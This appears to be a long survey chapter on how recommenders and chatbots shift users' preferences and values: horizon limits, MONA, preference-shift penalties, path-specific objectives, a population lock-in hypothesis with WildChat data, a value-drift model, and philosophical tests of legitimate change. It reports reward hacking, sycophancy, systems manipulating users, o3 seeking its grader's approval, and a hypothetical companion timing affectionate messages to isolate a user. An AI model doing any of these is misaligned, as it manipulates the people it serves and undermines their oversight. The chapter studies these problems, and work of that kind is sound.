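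Shortening the horizon helps against slow manipulation but can encourage quick manipulation, such as clickbait. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, and only a system with a longer horizon accounts for that loss. This was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a horizon long enough to discourage clickbait might also be long enough for a system to learn to build habits in its users, so no single length is sure to prevent both.

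A system's effective horizon can also be longer than its training setup suggests. In 2016 YouTube trained its recommender to choose one video at a time, but scored each choice by watch time over the whole session, which depends on what happens after the video. According to Carroll and colleagues, some people who build recommenders expect repeated retraining on such a metric to produce the same result as long-term planning. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the finding that selection between versions can cancel the effect of a short horizon.

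*MONA* (2025) proposes a way to keep the horizon short without making a system useless at long tasks. Training optimizes only the next step, but the score for that step has two parts:

$$r=r^{I}+r^{A}$$

The first part is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The foresight then comes from the overseer. Training doesn't encourage a system to learn a multi-step trick that the overseer doesn't understand, because the trick earns no extra approval along the way.

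The method targets multi-step reward hacking but does not prevent single-step hacking, on the grounds that single-step hacking is easier to address. This is a serious gap when preferences can change, because one flattering answer can win approval immediately. If the overseer is also the user, earlier answers may already have influenced the person giving each approval.

Simply limiting a system's horizon requires no information about how people would have changed without the system. This makes the limit easy to apply, but a developer can't use it to find out whether the system is changing anyone. MONA's overseer does need such information, because judging whether an action improves someone's prospects means comparing them with what would have happened without the action.

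### Penalties for changing preferences

Another approach is to estimate how a recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it, and penalize changes that look suspicious. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on logs of what people saw and chose. The model infers how their preferences changed, and can then simulate how the same people would respond to a recommender they have never used.

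The team doesn't try to define good changes. It names two "safe" reference points and treats large departures from them as a reason for concern. One is the person's initial preferences. The other is the preferences they would develop with a recommender that picks items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat r(u_t,x_t)+\nu_1\,\hat r(u_0,x_t)+\nu_2\,\hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}},x_t)\Big]$$

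Here x_t is the item the person chooses, and r̂ is its value to someone with the given preferences. The person's preferences are u_t under the new recommender, u₀ at the start and u_t^rnd under the random one. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the reference points count. An item scores well if the person likes it now and would also have liked it without the recommender's influence.

The team tested this on simulated users who are more predictable when they hold certain preferences, which gives a recommender a reason to move them there. These are the total scores over ten steps:

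| Value of the chosen items, judged by | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users would have found the items worthless by their initial preferences. The improvement in the last column is less impressive because training directly rewarded all three measures. The drop in engagement is more informative, at 30% compared with the unpenalized long-horizon system but only 7.5% compared with the short-horizon one.

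The team trained those recommenders on the true simulated users, which no company could do. When it trained on its learned model of the users instead, the penalized recommender did almost as well, with a combined score of 15.5 rather than 16.1. The learned model was less reliable for measuring harm. It overestimated the combined score of the unpenalized long-horizon recommender from the table, at 8.9 instead of 6.3. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a company that relied on a fixed score threshold could have approved a bad one.

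The method depends heavily on its reference points. Penalizing any departure from initial preferences would discourage people from developing new interests. Random recommendations allow for change, but they also influence people, and few would keep using a feed of random videos for long. A newest-first feed would be a more practical comparison. But an algorithm can keep influencing people after they switch to such a feed, as it did on X, so the behavior of long-time users can't show what would have happened without the algorithm.

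### Leaving out the path through preferences

A penalty discourages change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, aim only to stop a system from profiting by it. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation. A person's political beliefs are an example. An ordinary system picks the action a with the highest expected score, including whatever it gains through the effect of a on the delicate part, Z. Their system instead maximizes

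$$\mathbb{E}\big[U(a,Z_{\bar a})\big]$$

Here Z_ā is how the delicate part would have developed under some default action ā. The calculation leaves out any gain that comes through Z.

The paper illustrates this with a robot that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The robot could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates as though the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. It doesn't try to keep the person there, though, and if they fall in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

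If Bob starts in his natural state and the default is inaction, this objective counts every conspiracy video as −100, because it ignores any conversion the system causes. If a friend later converted him, the system could start serving his new interest. The choice of default matters, because if the designers fix Bob's preferences at their starting point and he is already a conspiracy theorist, they get the same lock-in as before.

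Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, so the recommender could still gain by serving users well enough to bring them back. They estimated the natural course of interests by simulating a random recommender, applying a simple rule, or keeping the initial interests fixed. All three methods reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Context swapping reduced the drift at first but eventually led to more drift.

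Some drift remained under every method, and even random recommendations caused some, because users in the simulation always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it changes their interests faster, even without an incentive to. The objective is therefore safe only if side effects are mostly harmless, a condition the paper calls stability. The narrowing that follows from ordinary retraining is also a side effect, so removing the incentive to manipulate people would not stop it.

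The information this method needs is harder to get than an A/B test result. The method has to predict how someone would respond to the new recommender's choices if they had the preferences the default recommender would have given them. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure this directly, because nobody has one recommender's history and the other's preferences. Designers have to rely on simulation or further assumptions. They also have to observe preferences, at least partly, and decide which parts of a person are delicate. Farquhar and colleagues describe that choice as a complicated ethical decision.

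### Applying this to chatbots

Carroll's and Farquhar's teams tested their methods in simulated recommenders and small grid environments, not on language models. The evidence from chatbots is more about the problem than the remedies. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, models learned to exploit vulnerable users even without stable training on long conversations, so a short horizon didn't prevent harm.

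If a grader learns from users, a model that seeks the grader's approval would have a reason to influence those users. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 tended to seek their grader's approval in the 2026 tests, but the tests only varied the model's beliefs about the grader. The model had no way to change the grader, so nobody knows whether it would have tried.

Meta's 2025 experiment with heart reactions shows a partial safeguard in a working product. Han and colleagues trained the chatbot against three reward models. The first learned from users' hearts, the second learned from expert annotators' choices, and the third penalized harmful replies. Even if the chatbot changed what users like, the second and third models would keep rewarding the same replies as before. The team left the heart data mostly unfiltered to avoid introducing its own biases, so any taste the chatbot had encouraged in users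 could still affect the reward through the first model.

To use a preference penalty or a path-specific objective on a chatbot, a developer would need to know how the preferences of similar people develop without the chatbot. The 28-day study of ChatGPT could not show this. A useful study would randomly assign some people to go without the chatbot, ask both groups the same questions for months, and include enough people who had never used any chatbot. Such people will become harder to find as use spreads.

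## Lock-in and loss of diversity across a population

A chatbot with millions of users learns from and answers all of them, so one person's opinion can reach another through the model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could lock in the beliefs of a whole population. Models learn people's beliefs from their writing, repeat those beliefs in their answers, and learn them again from what people write next. Over time, ideas would become less varied, and some false beliefs might never go away. This requires only that people trust the model while it learns from them, whereas the reward lock-in of a single user requires an objective that favors old preferences.

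A society can lose diversity without being locked in, if evidence convinces its members to agree. It can also be locked in while its members disagree, if each of them ignores new evidence. Qiu and colleagues treat falling diversity as an early sign of lock-in but accept that it is a weaker condition.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In their formal model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as how dangerous a drug is. Each of them receives a new, imperfect observation every round, and also takes account of what others believe. Confidence then grows according to

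$$q_{t+1}=p_{t+1}+Wq_t$$

Here p is the confidence that each one's own observations justify, q is their total confidence, and W records how much each trusts the others. People listen only to the AI, with trust λ₂, and the AI listens to each of n people, with trust λ₁. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has no chance of settling on the truth if

$$\lambda_1\lambda_2\,n>1$$

If the product is below 1, errors disappear as observations accumulate.

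The cause is double counting. An observation passes from a person to the AI and back to the same person, who treats it as further evidence. In the long run, each round multiplies confidence by the square root of the product. If the product is 1.44, confidence grows by 20% per round, or about 9,000-fold in 50 rounds, even though each person has made only 50 observations. By then new evidence hardly affects anyone's estimate, even if the early observations were misleading.

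How easily a real system would meet this condition depends on how it combines its users' beliefs. If the AI adds up the confidence of a million people as though each had independent evidence (λ₁ = 1), lock-in requires only that λ₂ exceed one millionth. If it averages their confidence instead (λ₁ = 1/n), λ₂ has to exceed 1, so people would have to give the AI's confidence more than its full weight. Nobody knows which description fits a language model better. The theorem also assumes that people never notice the repetition. Its proof is about facts and doesn't carry over directly to values, because there is no true answer to converge on when people decide how much loyalty should count against fairness.

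### Simulated believers

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models in place of people. They took four topics from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that could see everyone's beliefs, and then updated their own. The variety of opinions fell on all four topics, and the groups ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. Opinions on it started around 0.5 and ended around 0.9.

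The instructions make this result less surprising. They described the authority to the simulated people as having expertise, barred them from calling the issue complex, and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. The authority had to choose one of the existing beliefs, and no new evidence arrived.

A simulation without any humans probably exaggerates how fast a real population would converge. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which networks revised stories. AI-only networks lost diversity, while mixed networks of humans and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. The paper also cites preliminary evidence that mixed networks end up less polarized.

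### What people wrote to ChatGPT

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. Qiu and colleagues used about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over one year, and removed 98,000 that looked automated. They had language models extract concepts such as "climate change" from the rest, and arranged the concepts in a tree from broad themes to specific ideas. The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

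Their main measure, lineage diversity, compares random pairs of concepts from people's messages:

$$D=1-\frac{\log \mathbb{E}[K/b]}{\log K}$$

K is the number of concepts in the tree, and b is the number of concepts in the smallest branch that contains both members of a pair. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, D is 1 if every pair is so unrelated that its smallest shared branch is the whole tree, 0.5 if that branch always has 100 concepts, and 0 if the two concepts in every pair are identical.

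This measure is very sensitive to repetition. Suppose one concept makes up a tenth of all mentions, so that 1% of random pairs are identical, and all other pairs are unrelated. The average of K/b is then 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 101, and D falls from 1 to 0.5. A big news story or a few people who keep returning to one subject could have a large effect. The measure also records which topics people raise, not what they think, so two people who disagree about the death penalty both contribute the concept "death penalty".

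The team then tested whether diversity began to fall faster when the site switched to a new version of a model. They looked for a kink, an abrupt change in the slope of a trend, on the grounds that most other influences change smoothly. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches that the data allowed them to test, and each change was statistically significant. The results for the last GPT-3.5 update were fragile, however, because the change was not significant on four of the six measures of diversity and went upward on one of those four. Over the whole year, diversity in value-related concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.

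An analysis of the most active 1% of users gives a better idea of the size of the effect because it compares the same people before and after each update. All six measures fell, but only two fell significantly. One was topic entropy, which is high when someone's messages are spread evenly over many topics. It fell by a modest 0.106 per update, equivalent to losing about 7–10% of the topics if all were equally common (the exact figure depends on the logarithm used). This estimate is based on 227 people.

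Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. *Doom Researching* (2026) likewise treats it as partial support, since diversity rose in some periods.

### Other explanations for the drops

A population's messages can change because different people are writing them. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. The share of tasks that involved looking up simple facts fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, while the share that involved writing text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the shift came from newcomers who used Copilot differently from the start, rather than from individuals learning to use it differently. Among about 12,000 individuals the researchers followed, habits hardly changed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a platform where people practice for rated competitions. Established users didn't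 change their practice habits after ChatGPT appeared, while people who joined later practiced differently.

The use of WildChat changed even more. According to Hicke and Tomlinson, the share of text generation rose from 22.8% to 55.3% between March 2023 and September 2024, while the shares of simple lookups and more complex information gathering both fell by about half. Someone who wants a story written mentions different concepts from someone researching a question, so a change in tasks could reduce diversity without changing anyone's beliefs. WildChat's users also resembled Copilot's most active users, which makes it hard to accept Qiu and colleagues' description of the data as free of self-selection.

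Gradual changes of this kind would not normally produce a kink on the day of an update. However, a new version could produce one by attracting new users or being better at certain tasks. The analysis of individual users addresses the first possibility if WildChat identifies its users correctly. It uses a scrambled IP address, which several people can share and which changes when someone switches networks. This analysis also has the weakest statistical support.

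A change that coincides with a launch or update may also have another cause. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) studied communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as "Explain Like I'm Five". Compared with other communities of similar size, their monthly posts appeared to fall by 18.3% when ChatGPT launched. But a placebo test, which applied the same method to the years before the launch, found almost exactly the same decline. A similar check on WildChat would look for kinks on many dates without an update. If equally sharp ones were common, the three at the updates would be weak evidence that the updates had an effect. Two of the three versions also have January 25 in their names. If the site adopted them at around the same time, a single outside event could have affected both results.

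Even if the updates reduced diversity, the feedback loop may not be the reason. A new version might refuse more political questions, so people stop asking them. Its answers might also be more uniform for reasons unrelated to its users. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared the answers of 105 language models and found that newer releases gave more conventional answers in four of six model families, while the trend in Claude reversed. The average "surprisal" of an answer, which is lower when other models give the same answer, fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

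AI can make people's work more alike without retraining. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reviews experiments in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less diverse, and others that found less variety in collaborative writing and brainstorming. So the claim that AI use narrows what people produce has better support than the claim that the loop is locking in their beliefs. The WildChat design can rule out smooth trends as the cause of a sudden change, but it can't separate the effect of what a new version learned from its users from the effect of anything else that changed with the version.

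### Assistants that hold people to their past

Qiu and colleagues worry about one model that everyone shares. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, describes a form of lock-in that can occur even if everyone has their own assistant. The assistant learns a person's values, but what it has learned is always somewhat out of date, and its influence pulls the person back towards those older values.

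The model represents values as positions in a space. V is what a person values now, M is the assistant's model of those values, and E is the set of values that would serve the person best in current social conditions. At each step, M and V change as follows:

$$M_{t+1}=M_t+\lambda(V_t-M_t)$$

$$V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha(M_t-V_t)+w(E_t-V_t)+w_s(\bar V_t-V_t)+\text{noise}$$

λ is how fast the assistant updates, w is how fast the person learns from experience, and w_s is how strongly the average values of their friends, V̄, influence them. The researchers call α "alignment strength" but accept that this use of the term may not be standard. In practice it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards M.

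Suppose that E moves at a constant speed v, everyone faces the same E, and there is no noise. Eventually V and M move at that speed too, each some distance behind. For M to move at speed v, the gap between the person and the assistant has to be v/λ. The assistant therefore pulls the person back by αv/λ per step, and learning has to make up for that as well as keep pace with E. The person's steady lag is then

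$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

The table uses the paper's default settings, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. Lags are in steps, so a lag of 20 means a person's values fit the conditions of 20 steps ago. The last column follows from the same equations and describes a sudden change in E.

| Pull α | Person's lag | Assistant's lag | Gap between them | Steps to make up half of a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
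| 0 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 130 | 10 | 80 |

Faster updating shortens the person's lag. With α = 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces it from 120 steps to 40, although the researchers warn that rapid updates could make the system oscillate. They also propose weakening the pull whenever someone's values are far from E. A developer would have to estimate this distance from indirect signs, because nobody can observe E.

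#### The trust trap

People in the model decide how much to use the assistant by how well it matches them. The probability of use is

$$P=e^{-\gamma\lVert V-M\rVert^2}$$

With the default γ of 5 and a drift of 0.002 per step, the gap between person and assistant is 0.02 and P is 99.8%. Both values are the same in every row of the table, because the gap doesn't change whether someone is 20 steps behind or 120. The researchers call this a trust trap because the assistant seems to understand its user perfectly, so the user has no reason to notice that both are out of date.

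To represent sycophancy, they multiply the exponent by 1 − s, where a higher s means that flattery hides more of the mismatch. If the gap is 0.5, for example, an honest assistant is used 29% of the time, and one with s = 0.9 is used 88% of the time. They conclude that sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape.

The equations only partly support that conclusion. Use affects how often the assistant acts on someone's behalf according to outdated values, which can harm that person. But P doesn't appear in the rule for V, so the assistant pulls just as hard on the values of someone who has stopped using it. The equations could show that flattery keeps people's values in the past only if the pull depended on use.

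#### Slow recovery or permanent lock-in

One simulation applies a large, sudden change in E to two populations. The one with α = 0.1 recovers quickly, while the one with α = 0.5 is still far from the new conditions when the simulation ends 120 steps later. The researchers describe the second population as trapped, but their appendix proves that the effect of any single shock dies away for all positive parameter values. With the default values, the equations imply that 37% of the gap remains after 120 steps when α is 0.5, compared with 6% when α is 0.1. So the model predicts a long delay rather than permanent lock-in. A step has no fixed length, so the delay could last weeks or decades.

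The delay can also spread to society as a whole. In an extended version, institutions adapt to what people value at a rate k, and E then moves at only

$$\frac{v}{1+\frac{k}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}$$

If institutions adapt to people as fast as people adapt to their conditions (k = w), social change proceeds at half its original speed without the assistant's pull, at a third with α = 0.1, and at a seventh with α = 0.5. People would then lag less than in the table, but only because society would be changing more slowly.

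#### Differences between groups

In the basic model, personal assistants don't make people more alike, because once conditions stop changing, each assistant catches up with its own user and the pull disappears. Groups converge because of social influence, or because developers build the same fixed values into every assistant. Suppose two groups with no contact between them are best served by values at +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If α is 0.1 and each assistant moves towards the developer's values as fast as it moves towards its user's, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5. The case with shared developer values is closer to what Qiu and colleagues describe, since today's chatbots share a developer even when they remember each user separately.

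### Does a stronger pull always cost more?

The paper proves that, under steady drift, a stronger pull always increases the total error, so the best value of α is as close to zero as possible. The proof assumes that the assistant's only effect is a pull towards the past. But people also use assistants to learn about the world, which could help them adapt.

The effect is easy to check by adding a term that the paper leaves out, κα(E − V), where κ is how much current information the assistant brings for each unit of pull. The person's steady lag becomes

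$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda\,(w+\kappa\alpha)}\,v$$

The lag falls as α rises if κ is greater than w/λ, which is 0.5 with the default settings. With κ = 1, the lag falls from 20 steps at α = 0 to 13 at α = 0.1 and 11 at α = 0.5. With κ = 0.2, it rises from 20 to 29 to 40 steps over the same values of α. An influential assistant is therefore more likely to shorten the lag if it updates quickly, or if its users would otherwise learn slowly.

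The assistant can also lengthen the lag. In another of the paper's extensions, the assistant filters what people learn about the world and replaces part of that with its own picture of their values. If it replaces half, the lag at α = 0.1 rises from 40 steps to 90.

The theorem is therefore correct for the assistant it describes, but it doesn't show that influential assistants hold people back in general. That depends on whether they mostly give people new information or mostly confirm people's existing beliefs, and the evidence is mixed. The chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories gave people new information, but in some Claude conversations, users asked for confirmation of false beliefs and got it.

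The model also assumes that E always moves in a good direction. Tomašev and colleagues point out that it might not, for example if society stops protecting human rights. An assistant that held people to their earlier values would then be a safeguard.

### Too much change or too little

Much of the research on AI's influence is about changing people too much, through persuasion, flattery or manipulation. The DeepMind model raises the concern that AI will change people too little, and Qiu and colleagues' hypothesis combines the two, because people first move towards a shared view and then stop moving. These possibilities would produce different patterns in the same data:

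| What is happening | A person's values over time | Differences between people | Response to new circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuades people | Change faster than without AI | Shrink if AI pushes everyone the same way | Values may change without any new circumstances |
| A shared model echoes its users | Change, then settle | Shrink | Weak, even after a long time |
| A personal assistant pulls people back | Change more slowly than without AI | Largely persist | Delayed |
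| Only the mix of users changes | Same as without AI | Change in the totals only | Same as without AI |

Usage logs alone can't separate these patterns. For example, Hicke and Tomlinson found that habits were sticky, which is consistent with an assistant holding people back but also with ordinary habits that AI doesn't affect. The study measured things like task type and sentence length, so people's values could have changed a great deal without showing up in its data.

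A long-running survey with a comparison group that doesn't use AI could distinguish most of the rows. It would be especially useful around an event that gives people a reason to reconsider, such as a war or a major court ruling, because an echo and a delay look alike until something changes. A company could also test the personal pull directly by clearing the assistant's memory for a random group of users. If the DeepMind model is right, these users' values should then adapt faster than other users' values.

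Testing Qiu and colleagues' loop requires an experiment on training. A company could train two versions of its next model that differ only in whether the data include recent conversations with users, then randomly assign users to one or the other. If the version trained on those conversations narrowed users' views more, the loop would be responsible for the difference. Qiu and colleagues note that AI companies are well placed to run randomized studies. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers to study how people react when it echoes their views, but this would not show whether retraining causes the echoing.

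## Telling value drift from legitimate change

People's values can change without anything having gone wrong. Teenagers care more than adults about novelty and the approval of their peers, while older people tend to care more about emotionally meaningful relationships. Societies revise their morals too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research on such changes and conclude that AI systems cannot avoid taking part in them. A system that held everyone to their present values would also wrong them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that such a system could keep people from the experiences through which values often change.

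Some apparent changes in values are really noise or changes in belief. People may answer the same moral question differently on two days because their answers are partly random. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests using training methods that tolerate noise in this case. When the change is legitimate, it suggests reweighting people's feedback. Other changes in behavior come from new beliefs, as in the earlier example of the apology. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes learning from genuine value change, which doesn't make a person better informed. More information can't settle whether a genuine change is legitimate, so judging that requires a different kind of test.

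### When a technology gives people reason to change

*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (Van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) uses the philosopher John Dewey's ideas to explain how technology changes values. A new technology can put people in an unsettling situation that their existing values don't fit. They look into it, try out solutions, and may reinterpret an old value or form a new one.

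*Ethics from Within* (Kudina and Verbeek, 2019) examines online discussions of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera. When Google introduced it in 2013, the company treated privacy as the wearers' control over their own data. That didn't help the people around them, who couldn't tell whether the glasses were recording. In the discussions, people worked out new meanings of privacy in response. Few would call this drift, because people noticed a problem and argued about it.

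For Dewey, the fact that people want something only raises the question of whether it is worth wanting. Discomfort with Glass led people to ask that question. A system trained on approval tends to remove discomfort, so it could change people's values without giving them a reason to examine the change.

*Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) explores the idea that values are beliefs about what is good, and that people can justifiably revise them after new information or experience. This idea fits the Glass case well, but it is harder to apply when the system that changes people also supplies most of their new experience.

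### Endorsement before and after

Under one test, a change is legitimate if the person would have accepted it beforehand. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. If he does ask in middle age, his change of mind fails the test, because his younger self would have rejected it. This protects his earlier commitment, but the same reasoning would let anyone's convictions at twenty overrule what they learned afterwards.

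The opposite test relies on the later self's judgment. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a version for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing options, such as listing healthy food first on a menu. They consider a nudge acceptable if people would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and time to reflect.

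Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a case that this test gets wrong. A person prefers a life without children, but the government nudges them into adopting. They come to love the child and are glad they were nudged. The nudge therefore passes the test, but only because it changed the values they use to judge it. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, also treats nudges that create people's later preferences as a separate category.

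Adaptive preferences cause a similar problem. The philosopher Jon Elster took his example from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Similarly, someone with no prospect of close friendship may stop wanting it and be sincerely content. One way to check is to restore the missing option and see whether the old preference returns.

Sharma and colleagues relied on users' later judgment to look for signs that Claude had actually distorted their values. Their instructions required users to connect their regret or discomfort to the AI's influence, for example by saying that it had talked them into a moral position. This avoids blaming Claude for what a therapist or a friend did. But the method can't detect people who are happy with how Claude changed them.

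Requiring approval both before and after a change would rule out the adoption nudge, but it would also let the earlier self veto the change, which brings back the problem of the Russian's promise.

### Weighing the selves

Pettigrew's own solution is a compromise between the selves. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves and scores each option by a weighted average:

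$$V(o)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(o)$$

Here u_i(o) is how much self i values option o, and w_i is that self's weight. The future selves who count are those who would exist if the person chose o. So the parent the person would become helps judge adoption, and the older child-free person they would become helps judge staying child-free.

The formula doesn't determine the weights, and the weight of past selves is especially hard to choose. In another of Parfit's cases, a man who wanted above all to be a poet when he was young no longer wants to write. If his past self has enough weight, he should write poems even though he doesn't want to now. But if past selves have no weight, a system that changes someone's ambitions also removes the old ones from the calculation.

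### How the change came about

Another approach is to judge the process instead of the result, which avoids having to decide which values are correct. A change is then suspect if it depends on deception, bypasses people's ability to reason, or leaves them without real alternatives. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites the philosopher Ben Colburn's argument that unconscious influence undermines autonomy, because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. It also proposes that people have "preference-change preferences", or preferences about how others may change what they want.

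A test that rejects every value change that bypasses reasoning has trouble with what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, which change a person's core values. Becoming a parent does so largely through attachment, and no argument or information can fully prepare someone for it. The test would therefore make parents' love for their children illegitimate. Asking people what they think of the result may not help, because they might be happy with either choice, as Paul and Sunstein (2025) point out in *As Judged by Themselves*. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which Paul finds value in discovering how one's preferences evolve, even when the choice brings hardship.

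That makes consent to the discovery important. Prospective parents know they are about to change, even if they can't know what it will be like. People who download an app to practice their French don't expect it to change whom they confide in.

The last test compares people's values with those they would have developed without the system. The formal version covered earlier, which scores a system by people's natural preferences, needs a baseline that is hard to observe. Even a perfectly measured baseline can be a bad standard, because people's preferences without AI may reflect addiction, discrimination or resignation. For example, if people had stopped wanting something because they couldn't get it, a system that put it within reach and revived their desire for it would count as interfering.

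### A year with an AI companion

Suppose Ana has a few close friends and would be dismayed at the idea of preferring a chatbot to them. She starts talking to an AI companion every evening. A year later she prefers it to her friends, who have mostly stopped calling, and she says she is happier. The companion never told her anything false. But its developer trained it to increase return visits, and it learned to send affectionate messages at the times she usually went out. Similar people who didn't use a companion kept their friends.

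| Test | Result for Ana | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self | Drift | She had hoped to rely less on her friends |
| Later self | Legitimate | She comes to regret the year |
| Weighted selves | Drift, if the selves count equally | Much more weight for her later self |
| Process | Drift | No hidden pressure, and friends still within reach |
| Life without the companion | Drift | She would have lost her friends anyway |

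The weighted result depends on invented but plausible numbers. Say that a year ago she rated a life centered on friends at 8 out of 10 and one centered on a companion at 2. She now rates the companion life at 9, and without the companion she would by now rate her life with friends at 6. If w is the weight of her earlier self, the two lives score

$$V_{\text{companion}}=2w+9(1-w),\qquad V_{\text{friends}}=8w+6(1-w)$$

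With equal weights, friends win by 7 to 5.5, and they win whenever w is above one third. If a more absorbing companion raised Ana's present rating from 9 to 10, friends would win only if w were above 0.4. A developer could therefore do better on this test by making Ana more attached, much as either version of Bob could win by exaggerating his preferences.

The five tests measure different things, so agreement among four of them doesn't settle the question. If Ana had been isolated from the start, she might have welcomed the companion in advance, and her life without it would have been lonelier. The tests based on her earlier self and on life without the companion would favor the change, but the messages timed to keep her at home would still be objectionable. Although an honest process doesn't guarantee that Ana is better off, the process test is the most useful one for developers, because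 it mostly concerns their own conduct and they can apply it without knowing how much she ought to value friendship.

Ana's stated preference should also get a check like the fox's, because the experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that it might partly reflect what she has stopped doing. She could spend several evenings with her friends and then be asked again. If her preference stays the same, that is better evidence than another month of use.

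### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran propose to make such questions part of alignment. They argue that a system should satisfy people's preferences only within limits on how it may change those preferences. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Ana's wish to stay in tonight is a momentary want, while her idea of herself as a loyal friend belongs with the commitments tied to identity.

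The system still tries to improve the person's well-being, subject to five requirements:

- It should not cause too much conflict between the layers.
- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back.
- The system's influence on preferences should stay within a limit.
- Factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences should not grow on average.
- When the system is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

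The limit on influence has the most specific formula. It compares the person's preferences θ under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le\delta_{\max},\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B$$

Here d measures the distance between the two expected states, δ_max is the largest gap allowed at any time, and B is the limit on the total gap. The baseline can vary with the context. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor rather than no teaching.

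Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits only how far they can be from the baseline, so someone's preferences could move the full distance in a day. The budget also shrinks for as long as a change lasts. If Ana's preferences settled 0.2 units from the baseline, a budget of 10 would run out after 50 weekly steps. Any permanent change would eventually use up the budget, including one she was right to make.

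Looking back from the end has the same weakness as other judgments by the later self, but the limit on influence partly compensates for it. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and leave the thresholds, distances and baseline open. Under their proposal, developers would have to state these choices in the design, whereas now they mostly make them by default when they pick a reward.

The requirements could also depend on how much a system influences people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that greater power over preferences calls for more reflective endorsement, disclosure, contestability and reversibility, and for independent measures of well-being. Kanwal and Tran likewise want stronger guarantees for systems that persist, personalize or strongly influence people. By that standard, Ana's companion would need much closer scrutiny than a navigation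 app.

### The charge of paternalism

A critic could object that if Ana is happy, nobody else is entitled to decide that her preference isn't really hers. The objection is serious because every test except the later self's can overrule what she now says. Pettigrew distinguishes means paternalism, which helps people reach their own goals, from ends paternalism, which replaces those goals with better ones. Even means paternalism, the milder kind, requires contested judgments. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension and would be better off in retirement paying £200. Whether a nudge towards £200 corrects a mistake depends on whether it is irrational to care much less about one's future self than about one's present self, and theorists disagree about that.

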